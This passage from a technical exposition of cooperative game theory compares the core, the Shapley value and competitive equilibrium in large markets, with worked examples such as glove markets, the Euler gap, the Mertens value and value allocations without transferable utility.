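All three functions equal 1 at (1, 1), and the value divides this equally between the types by symmetry. The second function has decreasing returns, so two equal halves of the population are worth 0.63 each, or 1.26 in total, and no division of 1 can satisfy both. The third has increasing returns, so small groups are worth so little that they have hardly any power to object, and the core is large even though v is smooth.

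In *The core of large differentiable TU games*, Epstein and Marinacci (2001) generalize the dichotomy in the first two rows. For suitable non-atomic games, the core is either empty or a single distribution of payoffs, which derivatives of the worth function determine explicitly. They conclude that core theory for such games "may be reduced to calculus". The third function cannot belong to this class, so the result does not extend to all non-atomic games.

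Einy and colleagues prove that a smooth, non-decreasing and concave worth function has a non-empty core exactly when the marginal products add up to the total worth, meaning that Euler's equation holds at the profile of the whole population. They also show that a non-empty core requires homogeneity only along the line of proportional samples. Their example is √(xy) multiplied by 1 − ε(x − y)², where ε is a tiny positive number. With equal numbers of both types this equals √(xy), so the grand coalition has a non-empty core. But the function is not homogeneous elsewhere, and some unbalanced coalitions, treated as games of their own, have empty cores.

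Concavity is not necessary either. In another of their examples, there is only one type, and a fraction x of the population is worth 3x² up to x = 1/2 and −x² + 4x − 1 beyond that. Small groups therefore have increasing returns. The whole population is worth 2, the slope of the curve there is also 2, and the line 2x never falls below the curve. The core therefore contains only the allocation that pays everyone at the rate of 2.

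### Marginal products and prices

Under the neoclassical marginal productivity theory of distribution, each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Ostroy and Song (2025), in *Positively Homogeneous Saddle-Functions and Euler's Theorem in Games*, apply this idea to cooperative games by treating the players as the inputs and their total utility as the output. Euler's theorem is the consistency condition that payments by marginal product add up to exactly the output. Otherwise, the theory could not describe how the output is divided.

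In a small market, the traders' marginal contributions add up to more than the market's total worth. With k traders of each type, one trader's departure reduces the worth by k − √(k(k − 1)).

| Traders of each type | One trader's marginal product | Sum over all traders | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 2.343 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.513 | 10.263 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.501 | 100.251 | 100 |

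With one trader of each type, both are indispensable and each could claim the whole worth. As the number k of traders of each type grows, a trader's marginal product falls toward 1/2, the partial derivative of v at every profile (k, k). The claims always add up to more than the worth, and the excess settles at about 1/4 for the whole market. As a share of the worth, it falls from 100 percent to 0.25 percent. Ostroy and Song measure the excess per copy of the market and call it the Euler gap. This gap vanishes in the limit here because v is smooth, but it need not vanish at a kink.

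The Shapley value avoids excess claims by averaging over coalitions of all sizes, and in a large smooth market the averaging changes nothing.

Traders who are paid their marginal product also have no reason to lie about their preferences. Suppose traders report their utilities, the goods are allocated to maximize the reported total, and one trader receives the total worth minus what the others could have without that trader. The subtracted amount does not depend on the trader's own report, so a false report can only move the goods to an allocation with a smaller true total, and the trader bears the whole loss. Ostroy and Song prove that no individual can gain by misreporting when the gap is zero.

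The gradient can also be interpreted as prices. In the market with profile (1, 4), suppose a unit of good a costs 1 unit of money and a unit of good b costs 1/4. Buyers then do best by buying four units of b for every unit of a. A bundle with s units of a and 4s units of b gives utility 2s and costs 2s, so buyers break even for any s. Each trader's payoff is the market price of what they brought, which is 1 for the first type and 1/4 for the second. Demand can match supply because the market contains the two goods in the same ratio. Einy and colleagues show that in every market where traders share a utility function like this one, the supporting slopes are competitive prices and the core payoffs are the values of the traders' endowments at those prices.

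When utilities have diminishing returns, buyers also gain from what they purchase. In a market with just one good, let first-type traders own one unit each and second-type traders own none, and let everyone's utility from a units of the good and m units of money be √a + m. A coalition of x first-type and y second-type traders does best by sharing its x units equally, which makes it worth √(x(x + y)). This is still homogeneous, because doubling the number of traders of each type also doubles the goods. At the profile (1, 3), everyone consumes a quarter of a unit and gets utility 1/2 from it. The price equals marginal utility, which is 1. Second-type traders each pay 1/4 and gain 1/4. First-type traders each sell three quarters of a unit and end up with 1/2 + 3/4 = 5/4.

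The gradient of √(x(x + y)) at (1, 3) is also (5/4, 1/4). An extra trader's marginal product is the utility of the bundle they consume, plus the value of their endowment at market prices, minus the value of that bundle. This equals what the trader gets by buying and selling at those prices. Second-type traders earn 1/4 without owning any goods because they can pay for the good and value the first quarter of a unit more than first-type traders value the fourth quarter.

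Shapley (1964), in *Values of Large Games*, first established this connection for the value. He showed that for a general class of exchange economies with money, the Shapley value converges to the competitive equilibrium as the set of traders expands in fixed proportions. Aumann and Shapley modelled a continuum of players directly, in work collected in their 1974 book. In their production example, each producer has some raw material and a technology for turning it into finished goods, and a coalition may reallocate the material among its members. If every technology is smooth and output is bounded, the core contains only one distribution of the output, and the value is that same distribution.

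Edgeworth conjectured in 1881 that the core and the competitive allocations coincide in large markets. Economists proved many versions of this core equivalence from the 1960s onward. Core equivalence holds without smoothness, because a competitive market may have several equilibrium prices and the core then contains the payoffs for all of them. It is more demanding for the core to coincide with the value, because the value of a TU game is a single point and the core must then be a single point too.

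### An axiomatic explanation

Competitive equilibrium, the core and the value rest on very different ideas. In *An Equivalence Principle for Perfectly Competitive Economies*, Dubey and Neyman (1997) looked for properties common to all three that would explain why they coincide. They had answered this question for markets with money in 1984, and the 1997 paper extends the analysis to economies without money.

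They consider rules that assign a set of allocations to every smooth economy with a continuum of traders. Each allocation must be Pareto-optimal and leave nobody worse off than without trade. They then impose four axioms.

Anonymity requires that only endowments and preferences matter, so swapping the traders' names just swaps their bundles. Equity requires the rule to include at least one allocation that makes traders with identical characteristics equally well off.

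Consistency concerns economies whose goods split into two groups, say food and clothing, where a trader's ranking of the foods does not depend on the clothes they have, and vice versa. If the rule accepts one allocation of the food and another of the clothing, it must accept the combination, provided it is Pareto-optimal. Conversely, if the rule accepts an allocation in which nobody trades clothing, it must accept the same allocation of food when clothing isn't part of the economy. Dubey and Neyman based the first requirement on the conditional additivity axiom that Aumann used for the Shapley NTU value.

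Restricted continuity applies only to economies in which coalitions can almost transfer utility. If coalitions have nearly the same worths in two such economies, the rule must give nearly the same payoffs in both, at least where it picks outcomes with the largest total.

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms, and it selects the competitive allocations, even though the axioms involve neither prices nor objections by coalitions. To prove that another solution agrees with competitive equilibrium in these economies, it is enough to check the axioms, which the core and the value both satisfy.

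## The glove market: core and value without differentiability

In the smooth market with money, the core and the value were the same gradient. Gloves are the standard example of a market that is not smooth. Each trader of the first type owns a left glove and each trader of the second type owns a right glove. A pair sells for 1 and a single glove is worth nothing, so a coalition with x left gloves and y right gloves is worth

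v(x, y) = min(x, y).

Like √(xy), this function is positively homogeneous and superadditive, and therefore concave. But its graph consists of two flat pieces that meet in a ridge above the line x = y.

### When one kind of glove is in surplus

The function is smooth away from the ridge. If there are more right gloves than left gloves, another left glove adds 1 and another right glove adds nothing, so the gradient is (1, 0). In a large market with profile (1, 2), the core and the value both give 1 to each left-glove owner and 0 to each right-glove owner.

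With one left-glove owner and two right-glove owners, the core is already (1, 0, 0). The value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), because this game is the house sale with every amount divided by 6. As the market grows, with two right gloves for every left one, the value moves toward the core. A left-glove owner's payoff is 0.733 with two left gloves and four right ones, 0.802 with four and eight, and about 0.98 with 100 and 200. Right-glove owners earn something only if they arrive while left gloves are in surplus, and in a large market that happens only among the first few arrivals.

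The core reacts to the smallest surplus. Suppose a million people own left gloves and a million and one own right gloves. At least one right-glove owner will go without a partner, and can undercut any other right-glove owner who is earning something. In the core, all right-glove owners therefore get 0. The value changes much more gradually:

| Surplus of right gloves | Left-glove owner, core | Left-glove owner, value |
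|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5004 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 0.99 |

A random half of this market typically has several hundred more gloves of one kind than the other. A surplus of one glove hardly affects which kind is scarce in a random group, while a surplus of 10,000 nearly always decides it. With a surplus of one, the value lies outside the core, but the objection to it is trivial because if everyone except one right-glove owner broke away, two million people would share a gain of about half a unit.

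### The core at the kink

When the two kinds of glove are equally common, the profile lies on the ridge, where v has no gradient. Many planes touch the graph there without cutting through it. The set of their slopes is the subdifferential of v at that point. At (1, 1) it consists of all pairs (a, 1 − a) with a between 0 and 1, because the weighted average a·x + (1 − a)·y is never less than the smaller of x and y.

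Core payoffs are supporting slopes that divide the total exactly, so every split (a, 1 − a) is in the core. Each split is also competitive, because if a left glove costs a and a right glove costs 1 − a, a pair costs what it is worth, so buyers break even and supply can match demand.

Adding players does not narrow this range. The core is the whole range from (0, 1) to (1, 0) with one trader of each type, and it is the same with a million of each. In the market with worth √(xy), larger markets contained coalitions with new proportions of the two types, and these coalitions could object to more payoffs. Here the surplus gloves in an unbalanced coalition are useless, so the coalition can object only to payoffs that a single pair could already object to.

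The value is (1/2, 1/2) at every size, by symmetry. To see where the 1/2 comes from, suppose the owners enter a room in random order. A left-glove owner who arrives after many others is about equally likely to find left or right gloves in surplus. The newcomer adds 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, for an average of 1/2.

### Why averages of slopes stay in the core

The same reasoning shows that the value is in the core of any large market with money, smooth or not. Hart gives the argument informally. Newcomers' contributions to a random group are given by a slope of v at the group's profile, and the group has almost the same mix of types as the whole market. The plane with that slope never falls below v. As the group's mix approaches the market's, the plane comes to touch v at the market's profile, so in the limit each such slope is a core payoff. The value averages these slopes,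 and since the core of a TU game is convex, the average is also in the core.

In the glove market the slopes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the value is their midpoint. Paul Champsaur proved in 1975, without assuming differentiability, that value allocations are in the core in the limit of growing finite markets. Hart (1977), in *Values of Non-Differentiable Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved that every value allocation is competitive, which is the corresponding result for a continuum.

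The converse, that every stable and competitive split is a value, needs smoothness. The split (0.9, 0.1) is stable and competitive, but it is not a value. It would be one only if right gloves were in surplus in nine out of ten random groups, and the market contains equal numbers of left and right gloves. The value is one particular average of the slopes at the kink, all of which are in the core.

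### The Euler gap

The excess of marginal products over worth, which Ostroy and Song call the Euler gap, vanished in the large smooth market. For k copies of any market, with the sum running over the players in one copy, the formula is

gap = Σᵢ [ v(k copies) − v(k copies without i) ] − v(one copy).

With k left and k right gloves, if any owner leaves, a pair is broken and the total worth falls by 1. The gap is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for every k. With one left and two right gloves, the total worth falls by 1 if the left-glove owner leaves but doesn't change if a right-glove owner leaves, so the gap is 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0, even with only three players.

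Two other markets show what can happen in between. The first is the smooth market with worth √(xy) and equal numbers of both types. In the second, a product requires equal amounts of two ingredients, and each trader owns either 1 unit of one ingredient or 1.2 units of the other, so the worth is min(x, 1.2y).

| Market | 1 copy | 2 copies | 6 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves, one left and one right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
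| Gloves, one left and two right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ingredients, one trader of each type | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| √(xy), one trader of each type | 1 | 0.172 | 0.046 | 0.0025 |

In the ingredients market, six traders of the second type own 7.2 units, but only 6 are needed, so one of these traders can leave without causing any loss. More generally, Ostroy and Song prove that for functions made of flat pieces, the gap is exactly zero once the market is large enough, provided the function is smooth at the market's profile. If the function has a kink there, the gap stays above some positive number at every market size. For curved functions such as √(xy), the gap only approaches zero as the market grows.

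A zero gap means there is only one supporting slope. No core payoff gives a player more than their marginal product, because the others would then do better without that player. Core payoffs also add up to the total worth, so if the marginal products add up to that total, every player must receive exactly their marginal product, and there is only one core payoff.

The converse also holds in the limit of a large market. There, a type's marginal product is the highest payoff that type can get in the core, so the gap is the amount by which everyone's highest core payoffs together exceed what is available. In the balanced glove market, the highest core payoff is 1 for each type, so the two add up to 2, although only 1 is available.

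Ostroy and Song also state that the Shapley value coincides with the marginal products whenever there is a single slope. This is correct for large markets, but the three glove owners are a counterexample for small ones. Their only supporting slope is (1, 0, 0), but their Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

In *Competitive pricing and the core*, Joseph Ostroy treats supporting slopes as prices for individuals, like market prices for goods, and interprets differentiability as perfect substitutability between people. In the market with a surplus of right gloves, removing one left-glove owner lowers the total worth by 1, removing one right-glove owner lowers it by 0, and removing both lowers it by 1, the sum of the separate losses. In the balanced market, removing either owner lowers the total worth by 1, and so does removing both. Nobody can replace either owner, so each can claim credit for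 the same pair.

### Misreporting utility

Competitive markets supposedly leave individuals with no influence over prices. The glove market shows that large numbers alone do not guarantee this.

Suppose traders report their utilities and a rule picks the midpoint of the core of the reported game. If everyone is honest, each glove costs 1/2. Now suppose one left-glove owner falsely claims that a single left glove is worth 0.4 to them. In the reported game, they will not accept less than 0.4 for it. All left gloves must cost the same, because right-glove owners would otherwise switch to a cheaper one. The core therefore runs from a left-glove price of 0.4 to 1, and its midpoint is 0.7. One owner's lie has raised the price every left-glove owner receives, even in a market with a million of them.

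The liar would do even better by claiming 0.9, because any rule that selects a core payoff would have to give them at least that much. The limit is their marginal product of 1. If they claimed more, trading with them would appear wasteful, and they would be left with a useless glove.

Glove markets are a simple case of assignment markets, in which buyers and sellers trade one item each. *Sensitivity of fair prices in assignment market* (2023) notes that no price mechanism in such markets makes truthful reporting optimal for everyone. At the midpoint prices, however, nobody can gain more than half the size of their misreport. The false claim of 0.4 gains 0.2, which is exactly this limit.

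At (1, 2), players gain nothing from such a lie if the payoffs are in the core. The left-glove owner already gets 1, which is all they contribute. If a right-glove owner claims to value a single glove at 0.4, the other two players can trade without them. But a zero gap removes the incentive to lie only if players receive their marginal products. If the three players were paid the Shapley value instead, the left-glove owner could raise their payoff from 0.667 to 0.8 by claiming that a left glove alone is worth 0.4.

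Ostroy and Song derive the general result from two properties of the largest possible total utility. It is a homogeneous and superadditive function of the population when utilities are fixed, and therefore concave in the population. It is also a homogeneous and subadditive function of the utilities when the population is fixed, and therefore convex in the utilities. It is subadditive because a single outcome has to serve both sets of utilities when they are added together, whereas each set could have its own best outcome separately.

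Payoffs are slopes of the first function, and the second gives the effect of a change in someone's report on the total. When the gap is zero, everyone receives their full marginal product, so no one gains by lying, as in the smooth market. When the gap is positive, at least one person receives less than their marginal product and can capture part of the difference by misreporting.

In the large balanced market, a split can remove the incentive to lie for one side. At the split (1, 0), left-glove owners gain nothing by lying, but right-glove owners can gain a lot. No split removes the incentive for both sides, because their marginal products add up to 2 and a split divides only 1.

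### What a value means when the diagonal formula fails

The diagonal formula uses marginal products in perfect samples of the market. In the balanced glove market, these samples are the profiles (t, t), which are exactly where marginal products do not exist. Adding a left glove to a balanced sample leaves its worth unchanged, but removing one reduces its worth by 1. If we paid each type 0, nobody would get anything, and if we paid each type 1, the total would be 2.

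Averaging the two amounts gives the correct value of 1/2 per type here, but averaging does not work in general. Suppose a lamp requires a base, a bulb and a shade, each owned by a different type of trader, so that the worth is min(x, y, z). At a balanced sample, adding a base adds 0 and removing one reduces the worth by 1. The average is 1/2 for each of the three types, which sums to 3/2, but only 1 is available.

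A random sample is almost never perfectly balanced, so one part is almost always scarcer than the others. An extra unit of the scarcest part adds 1, and an extra unit of any other part adds nothing. A type's payoff is therefore the probability that its part is the scarcest in a random sample.

This probability depends on who owns the parts. Suppose there are a million of each type. If every part has a separate owner, the owners of each type get 1/3 of the total. Now suppose 10,000 dealers own 100 bases each, while every bulb and every shade has a separate owner. The number of bases in a random sample then varies ten times as much as the number of bulbs or shades, so bases are more often the scarcest part, and also more often the most plentiful. The dealers' share rises to about 0.48, and the owners of bulbs and of shades get about 0.26 each. If instead dealers own the bulbs and shades in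 lots of 100 and each base has a separate owner, the base owners' share falls to about 0.25.

All three versions approach the same worth function, min(x, y, z), because a coalition's worth depends on how many parts it has, not on how many people own them. The large market therefore has no asymptotic value, since that value must be the limit of the Shapley values in every sequence of finite markets that approximates the large market.

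Neyman reports that, in a class of market games that includes both examples, an asymptotic value exists exactly when the core has a centre of symmetry, a point through which it can be reflected onto itself. The core of the balanced glove market is a line segment with centre (1/2, 1/2), so that market has an asymptotic value. The lamp market has none, because its core is a triangle and triangles have no centre of symmetry.

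One response, which Hart proposed in 1980, is to add a population measure to the game. This measure gives the fraction of all people in each coalition. The deviations of a random sample from perfect balance then follow a normal distribution, as the central limit theorem suggests, and the resulting value is again an average of core points. But two markets with the same worth function can have different values if their population measures differ.

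In *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case* (1988), Jean-François Mertens looked for a value that depends only on the game. He moved each perfect sample a small random distance off the diagonal, calculated the marginal products there, and averaged them over the possible moves. The distribution of those moves is difficult to choose.

Hart explains how symmetry determines it. Suppose the owners of bases are divided into two groups with equally many bases. Let X be the random deviation for the first group, as a proportion of its bases, and let Y be the same for the second. The deviation for all bases, as a proportion of their number, is then (X + Y)/2. In a continuum, one can relabel the players so that either group takes the place of all the base owners. If a value does not depend on the players' names, X, Y and (X + Y)/2 must have the same distribution. X and Y must also be independent,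 because the groups have no members in common.

The normal distribution fails this test. The average of two independent normal variables has half the variance of each, which is the usual reason for averaging measurements. The Cauchy distribution passes. Its density is

1 / ( π(1 + x²) ),

and its tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. The average of two independent Cauchy variables has exactly the same distribution as each of them, and the same holds for any number. A constant would pass too, but it would move every type by the same proportion and leave the sample on the diagonal.

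In the lamp market, if the parts have independent deviations with the same distribution, each part is the scarcest with probability 1/3. Splitting the shade owners into two types, each with half of the shades, changes only the names, not the market. But if every type has an independent normal deviation with the same variance, the deviation for all shades becomes smaller than for the other parts, and the shade owners' total share falls from 0.333 to 0.304. With Cauchy deviations, their share remains 1/3.

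Mertens proved that essentially only one distribution of moves produces a value. Yair Tauman had already proved in *Value on a class of non-differentiable market games* that a unique value exists for glove games with any fixed number of kinds of glove, provided no one owns more than one kind. Mertens's method also covers markets in which the same people own several kinds, and many games that do not come from markets.

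### Choosing one point in the core

The Mertens value can select one core payoff when there are many. Haimanko (2002), in *Payoffs in Nondifferentiable Perfectly Competitive TU Economies*, showed that for markets with finitely many types of trader, the Mertens value is the only single-valued rule that satisfies four axioms. Payoffs must add up to the total worth. Relabelling the traders must relabel their payoffs in the same way. If a market consists of two unrelated parts, each trader's payoff must be the sum of the trader's payoffs in the two parts. The distance between the payoffs in two markets must not exceed the distance between the markets.

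Together, these axioms imply that the outcome is in the core, even though none of them involves objections by coalitions. Haimanko also points out that two markets with the same core must have the same Mertens value.

The first three axioms are nearly enough for gloves. The worth function can be written as

min(x, y) = ½(x + y) − ½|x − y|.

The first term gives every trader 1/2, regardless of what the others do. The second is worth 0 for the balanced market as a whole and treats the two types alike, so it pays neither of them. Haimanko uses the same argument to show that whenever the worth is the smaller of two linear functions that are equal for the whole market, the value is the average of their slopes. (The |x − y| term is not itself a market game, so the proof first extends the rule to differences between market games.)

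The fourth axiom allows the value to jump near the kink because of how Haimanko measures the distance between games. If each right-glove owner had 1.001 gloves instead of 1, no coalition's worth would rise by more than 0.1 percent of the total, but the large-market value would jump from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0). Haimanko's measure adds up all the rises and falls in the difference between two games as a coalition grows, and a growing coalition can cross the kink many times. By this measure the two markets are at least 1 apart.

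Edhan (2012), in *Payoffs in Nondifferentiable Perfectly Competitive TU Economies*, extended the result to markets without a fixed finite list of types. The Mertens value is also useful for small games. André Casajus and Harald Wiese proposed a value for games in which each player represents a type of agent and has a weight equal to the size of that type. *Shapley values non negatively weighted TU games* (2022) describes the justification that the payoffs match the Mertens value of an infinite game that includes all the agents. For one left-glove player and one right-glove player, that infinite game is the glove market. The two types split the payoff equally if their weights are equal, and otherwise the scarcer type gets everything.

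### Generalised gradients

*Fuzzy Games* (Aubin 1982) keeps all the slopes instead of averaging them. It covers games with fractional coalitions, like those behind the fuzzy core, and assumes that the worth function is positively homogeneous and has no infinitely steep parts, but not that it is smooth or concave.

The proposed solution is the generalised gradient, which Frank Clarke introduced in the 1970s. It consists of the limits of gradients at smooth points approaching the grand coalition, together with all weighted averages of those limits. This set is never empty, and each payoff vector in it divides the total worth exactly. It is the core if the game is superadditive, and the Shapley value in its gradient form if the game is smooth.

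For the balanced glove market, the limits are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the generalised gradient is the whole core. The worth function max(x, y), where either type is enough and the other adds nothing, has the same generalised gradient. But its core is empty, since each type could get 1 alone and only 1 is available in total. The generalised gradient therefore does not distinguish people who need each other from people who could replace each other. Aubin claims only that it brings competing solution concepts together, not that it is a good one itself.

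It also lacks the additivity of the Shapley value. The sum of min(x, y) and max(x, y) is x + y, whose only slope is (1, 1), but adding solutions of the two games can also give (2, 0). Every solution of a sum of games is a sum of their solutions, but where the functions have kinks, a sum of solutions may not be a solution of the summed game.

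## A large market without money: the gradient condition under non-transferable utility

In a large smooth market with money, each trader's payoff in both the core and the value is the gradient of total worth. Without money, we must choose utility weights before we can define total worth and differentiate it, and the resulting payoffs may require transfers that nobody can make. If the utilities are smooth, the weights that require no transfers give exactly the competitive allocations.

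### Many copies of the two traders

We now extend the earlier two-person trade to a market without money, with very many traders of each type in equal numbers. Each type-1 trader owns one unit of good a and has utility u₁ = (ab)^(1/2). Each type-2 trader owns one unit of good b and has utility u₂ = (ab)^(1/4).

Give type 1 a weight of 1 and type 2 a weight of m. To find the worth of a coalition with x traders of type 1 and y of type 2, measure the size of a bundle by w = √(ab). In an efficient arrangement everyone holds the two goods in the same proportion, so the members have a total size of √(xy) to divide among themselves. A type-1 trader gets utility w from a bundle of size w, and a type-2 trader gets √w. Moving a bundle of size w from type 1 to a type-2 trader therefore changes the weighted sum by m√w − w. This gain is largest at w = m²/4, where it also equals m²/4. The worth of the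 coalition is

v_λ(x, y) = √(xy) + m²y/4,

provided that the coalition has enough goods to give each type-2 member a bundle of that size. Near x = y, this is the case for every m below 2. The gradient at (1, 1) is

( 1/2, 1/2 + m²/4 ).

The worth is positively homogeneous, so in a large market this gradient is the Shapley value of the weighted game. At the point that maximizes the weighted sum, type-1 traders get 1 − m²/4 and type-2 traders get m²/2 after weighting. These payoffs equal the components of the gradient only if 1 − m²/4 = 1/2, which means m² = 2. The utilities are then u₁ = 1/2 and u₂ = √(1/2) ≈ 0.707.

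| Weight on u₂ | Weighted payoffs at the largest sum | Marginal products | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 and 0.500 | 0.500 and 0.750 | 0.250 from type 1 to type 2 |
| 1.155 | 0.667 and 0.667 | 0.500 and 0.833 | 0.167 from type 1 to type 2 |
| 1.414 | 0.500 and 1.000 | 0.500 and 1.000 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.438 and 1.125 | 0.500 and 1.063 | 0.063 from type 2 to type 1 |

Everyone ends up with half a unit of each good. This is also the competitive allocation, because at equal prices for a and b, each trader sells half a unit of the good they own and buys half a unit of the other.

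With equal weights, each type-1 trader would have to make a transfer of 1/4, which can be explained using prices. An extra unit of either good would add 1/2 to the weighted sum, so we set the price of each good at 1/2. A type-1 trader brings goods worth 1/2 to the market and takes home three quarters of a unit of each good, worth 3/4 in total. The difference of 1/4 is the transfer in the table.

### Why the utility scale stops mattering

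With one trader of each type, the value is the Nash solution, which gives trader 1 two thirds of the goods because trader 2 is more afraid of ending up with nothing. In the large market, traders of type 1 get only half, although both types have the same attitudes to risk as before.

To see how this happens, suppose there are k traders of each type, and let q = m²/4 be the size of the bundle that each type-2 trader gets. The term √(xy) in the worth function treats the types alike, so each trader gets 1/2 from it. The other term, qy, is a surplus of q for every type-2 trader, and it depends on type 1 only because type-2 traders can't trade without at least one type-1 trader. In a random order of arrival, a type-1 trader therefore collects part of this surplus only by being the first of their type to arrive. The chance of that is 1/k, and on average k/(k + 1) type-2 traders are already waiting.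 A type-1 trader's value is therefore

1/2 + q/(k + 1).

Setting this equal to 1 − q, the amount a type-1 trader actually gets, gives type 1 a fraction (k + 3)/(2k + 4) of the goods. The formula is exact up to k = 5. In larger markets, a few very unbalanced coalitions don't have enough goods for the worth formula to apply, but they hardly affect the result.

The core is easier to find, because it depends only on how people rank bundles. Replacing u₂ by its square therefore leaves the core unchanged and turns the economy into the market with worth √(xy). If type-1 traders have a fraction t of the goods, a coalition of i type-1 and j type-2 traders can object whenever ti + (1 − t)j is less than √(ij).

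| Traders of each type | Type 1's fraction of the goods, core | Type 1's fraction of the goods, value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.414 to 0.586 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.472 to 0.528 | 0.571 |
| 100 | 0.499 to 0.501 | 0.505 |
| limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As in the market with money, the value converges more slowly than the core and lies slightly outside it in the middle rows. If type 2's utility were √(ab) instead, the value would be 0.5 in every row. The choice of scale therefore changes the division by a sixth of the goods with two people, an eighth with two traders of each type, and about half a percent with a hundred of each type.

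The effect is larger with other utility scales. If the utilities are (ab)^c for type 1 and (ab)^d for type 2, with neither exponent above 1/2, the Nash solution for one pair gives trader 1 a fraction c/(c + d) of the goods. With c = 1/2 and d = 1/20, trader 2 is extremely cautious and gets only 9 percent. In a large market, traders this cautious still get half, because if one trader refuses them a fair price, a competitor will offer it.

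The weights still depend on the scale. With d = 1/20, type 2's weight is about 5.4 instead of 1.414, which compensates for the flatter utility function. Weighted payoffs also no longer have to be equal. At m² = 2, they are 1/2 for type 1 and 1 for type 2. In two-person bargaining, the only criterion of fairness was equal weighted gains, whereas here it is what a trader adds to the market.

Dubey and Neyman show that dependence on utility scales disappears in such markets generally. Each of their four axioms for large smooth economies has an ordinal version and a weaker cardinal one. For example, the ordinal consistency axiom applies whenever a trader's ranking of foods does not depend on their clothes, while the cardinal one applies only when the trader's utility is the sum of a utility from food and a utility from clothing. A rule that satisfies only the cardinal versions could give different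 allocations to people with the same tastes but different attitudes to risk. With two traders, the Nash solution is such a rule. In a large smooth market, even the cardinal versions allow only the competitive allocations, so independence from the scales follows without being assumed.

They define a value allocation as one that yields a Shapley NTU value. In an economy described only by preferences, an allocation qualifies if some choice of utility functions makes it a value allocation. For a single pair of traders, this definition would exclude almost nothing, since suitable exponents c and d give any split in which both get something, but in the large market all those choices give the same split.

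The scales must be concave. If type-2 traders had the utility ab, the weighted sum in a continuum would have no upper limit. Giving all the goods to a tenth of the type-2 traders, then to a hundredth, would raise the total tenfold at each step. No value would exist for those scales, although the competitive allocation and the core would not change.

### Marginal products and budgets

The argument for two types works for any number of types and goods. Let there be nₜ traders of type t, each with an endowment eₜ and a smooth, concave utility function uₜ that rises with every good. Fix positive weights λₜ, and let xₜ be the bundle each type-t trader gets when the goods are divided to maximize the weighted sum of utilities. Assume for now that everyone consumes some of every good.

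At this optimum, a little more of any good must add the same amount to the weighted sum whoever gets it, because otherwise one could increase the sum by moving some of that good from one person to another. So there is a single list of prices p, one for each good, such that

λₜ∇uₜ(xₜ) = p for every type t.

Here ∇uₜ is the list of type t's marginal utilities. Now add one small trader of type t. The newcomer enjoys a bundle xₜ, which adds λₜuₜ(xₜ) to the sum. The newcomer also brings eₜ and takes away xₜ, which changes what is left for the others by eₜ − xₜ. At the margin those goods are worth p·(eₜ − xₜ), their total value at prices p. The others may also rearrange their own bundles, but small rearrangements have no first-order effect at an optimum. The marginal product of type t is therefore

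∂v_λ/∂nₜ = λₜuₜ(xₜ) + p·(eₜ − xₜ).

The last terms sum to zero over all traders because the bundles together use exactly the goods the traders own. The remaining terms sum to the total worth, as Euler's theorem requires.

In the market with money, each trader's payoff had the same form: the utility of a bundle plus the value of the endowment minus the cost of the bundle. Here weighted utility takes the place of money, and the difference p·(eₜ − xₜ) is a payment that the traders have no means of making. A Shapley NTU value has to give each trader the marginal product without any such payment:

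λₜuₜ(xₜ) = λₜuₜ(xₜ) + p·(eₜ − xₜ), which means p·xₜ = p·eₜ.

The Euler condition for a market without money is that each trader's bundle has exactly the same market value as their endowment. When v_λ is smooth, marginal products add up to the total weighted worth whatever the weights, but the condition also requires that each trader's own bundle already provide their marginal product.

It follows quickly that such an allocation is competitive. Since uₜ is concave, any other bundle z satisfies

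λₜuₜ(z) ≤ λₜuₜ(xₜ) + p·(z − xₜ).

If the trader can afford z, then p·z ≤ p·eₜ = p·xₜ. The last term is then zero or negative, so z is no better than xₜ. Every trader therefore has the best bundle they can afford at prices p, and the markets clear because the allocation uses exactly the available goods.

The converse starts from a competitive allocation with prices p. A trader who has bought the best affordable bundle gets the same marginal utility per unit of money from every good, so ∇uₜ(xₜ) = μₜp for some positive number μₜ, the marginal utility of income. The weights λₜ = 1/μₜ then give λₜ∇uₜ(xₜ) = p, and the inequality above holds for them. Summing it over all traders shows that no other allocation of the same goods has a larger weighted sum of utilities, so the competitive allocation attains v_λ. Since every budget balances, each trader gets exactly their marginal product. In a large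 market the marginal products are the Shapley value of v_λ, so the competitive allocation is a value allocation.

If each good has a price of 1/2, the marginal utility of income at the competitive allocation is 1 for type 1 traders and 1/√2 for type 2 traders. The weights are the reciprocals, 1 and √2, as before.

The last step of the converse needs differentiability. Weighted competitive payoffs are always a supporting slope of v_λ, but they are certain to be the Shapley value only if v_λ has a single slope at the market's profile. Smooth utilities guarantee this, because the marginal utilities at xₜ determine p uniquely. It is enough for one type to have smooth utility and consume some of every good, because its marginal utilities then determine the prices for everybody.

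Nothing essential changes if some traders consume none of a good. Their weighted marginal utility for that good need only be at most its price. The inequality still holds because these traders can only increase their consumption of the good.

### The theorems of Aumann and Mas-Colell

This argument assumed that there are finitely many types and that the gradient is the value of the weighted game. Aumann (1975), in *Values of Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved the general theorem that value allocations are the same as competitive ones when there is a continuum of traders, who may all have different preferences and endowments. Mas-Colell (1977), in *Competitive and value allocations of large exchange economies*, provided the counterpart for finite markets that grow without limit. Both theorems assume differentiability, as Hart explains in his survey of these results. Results for growing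 markets also require equal treatment of identical traders, a condition met in the table above because all traders of a type have the same weight.

Aumann's theorem also needs convex preferences. Dubey and Neyman contrast this with core equivalence in a continuum, which holds without convexity. The two results differ because the core depends on comparing bundles, while the value depends on adding utilities. The example of the utility ab showed that adding utilities can cause problems even when preferences are convex.

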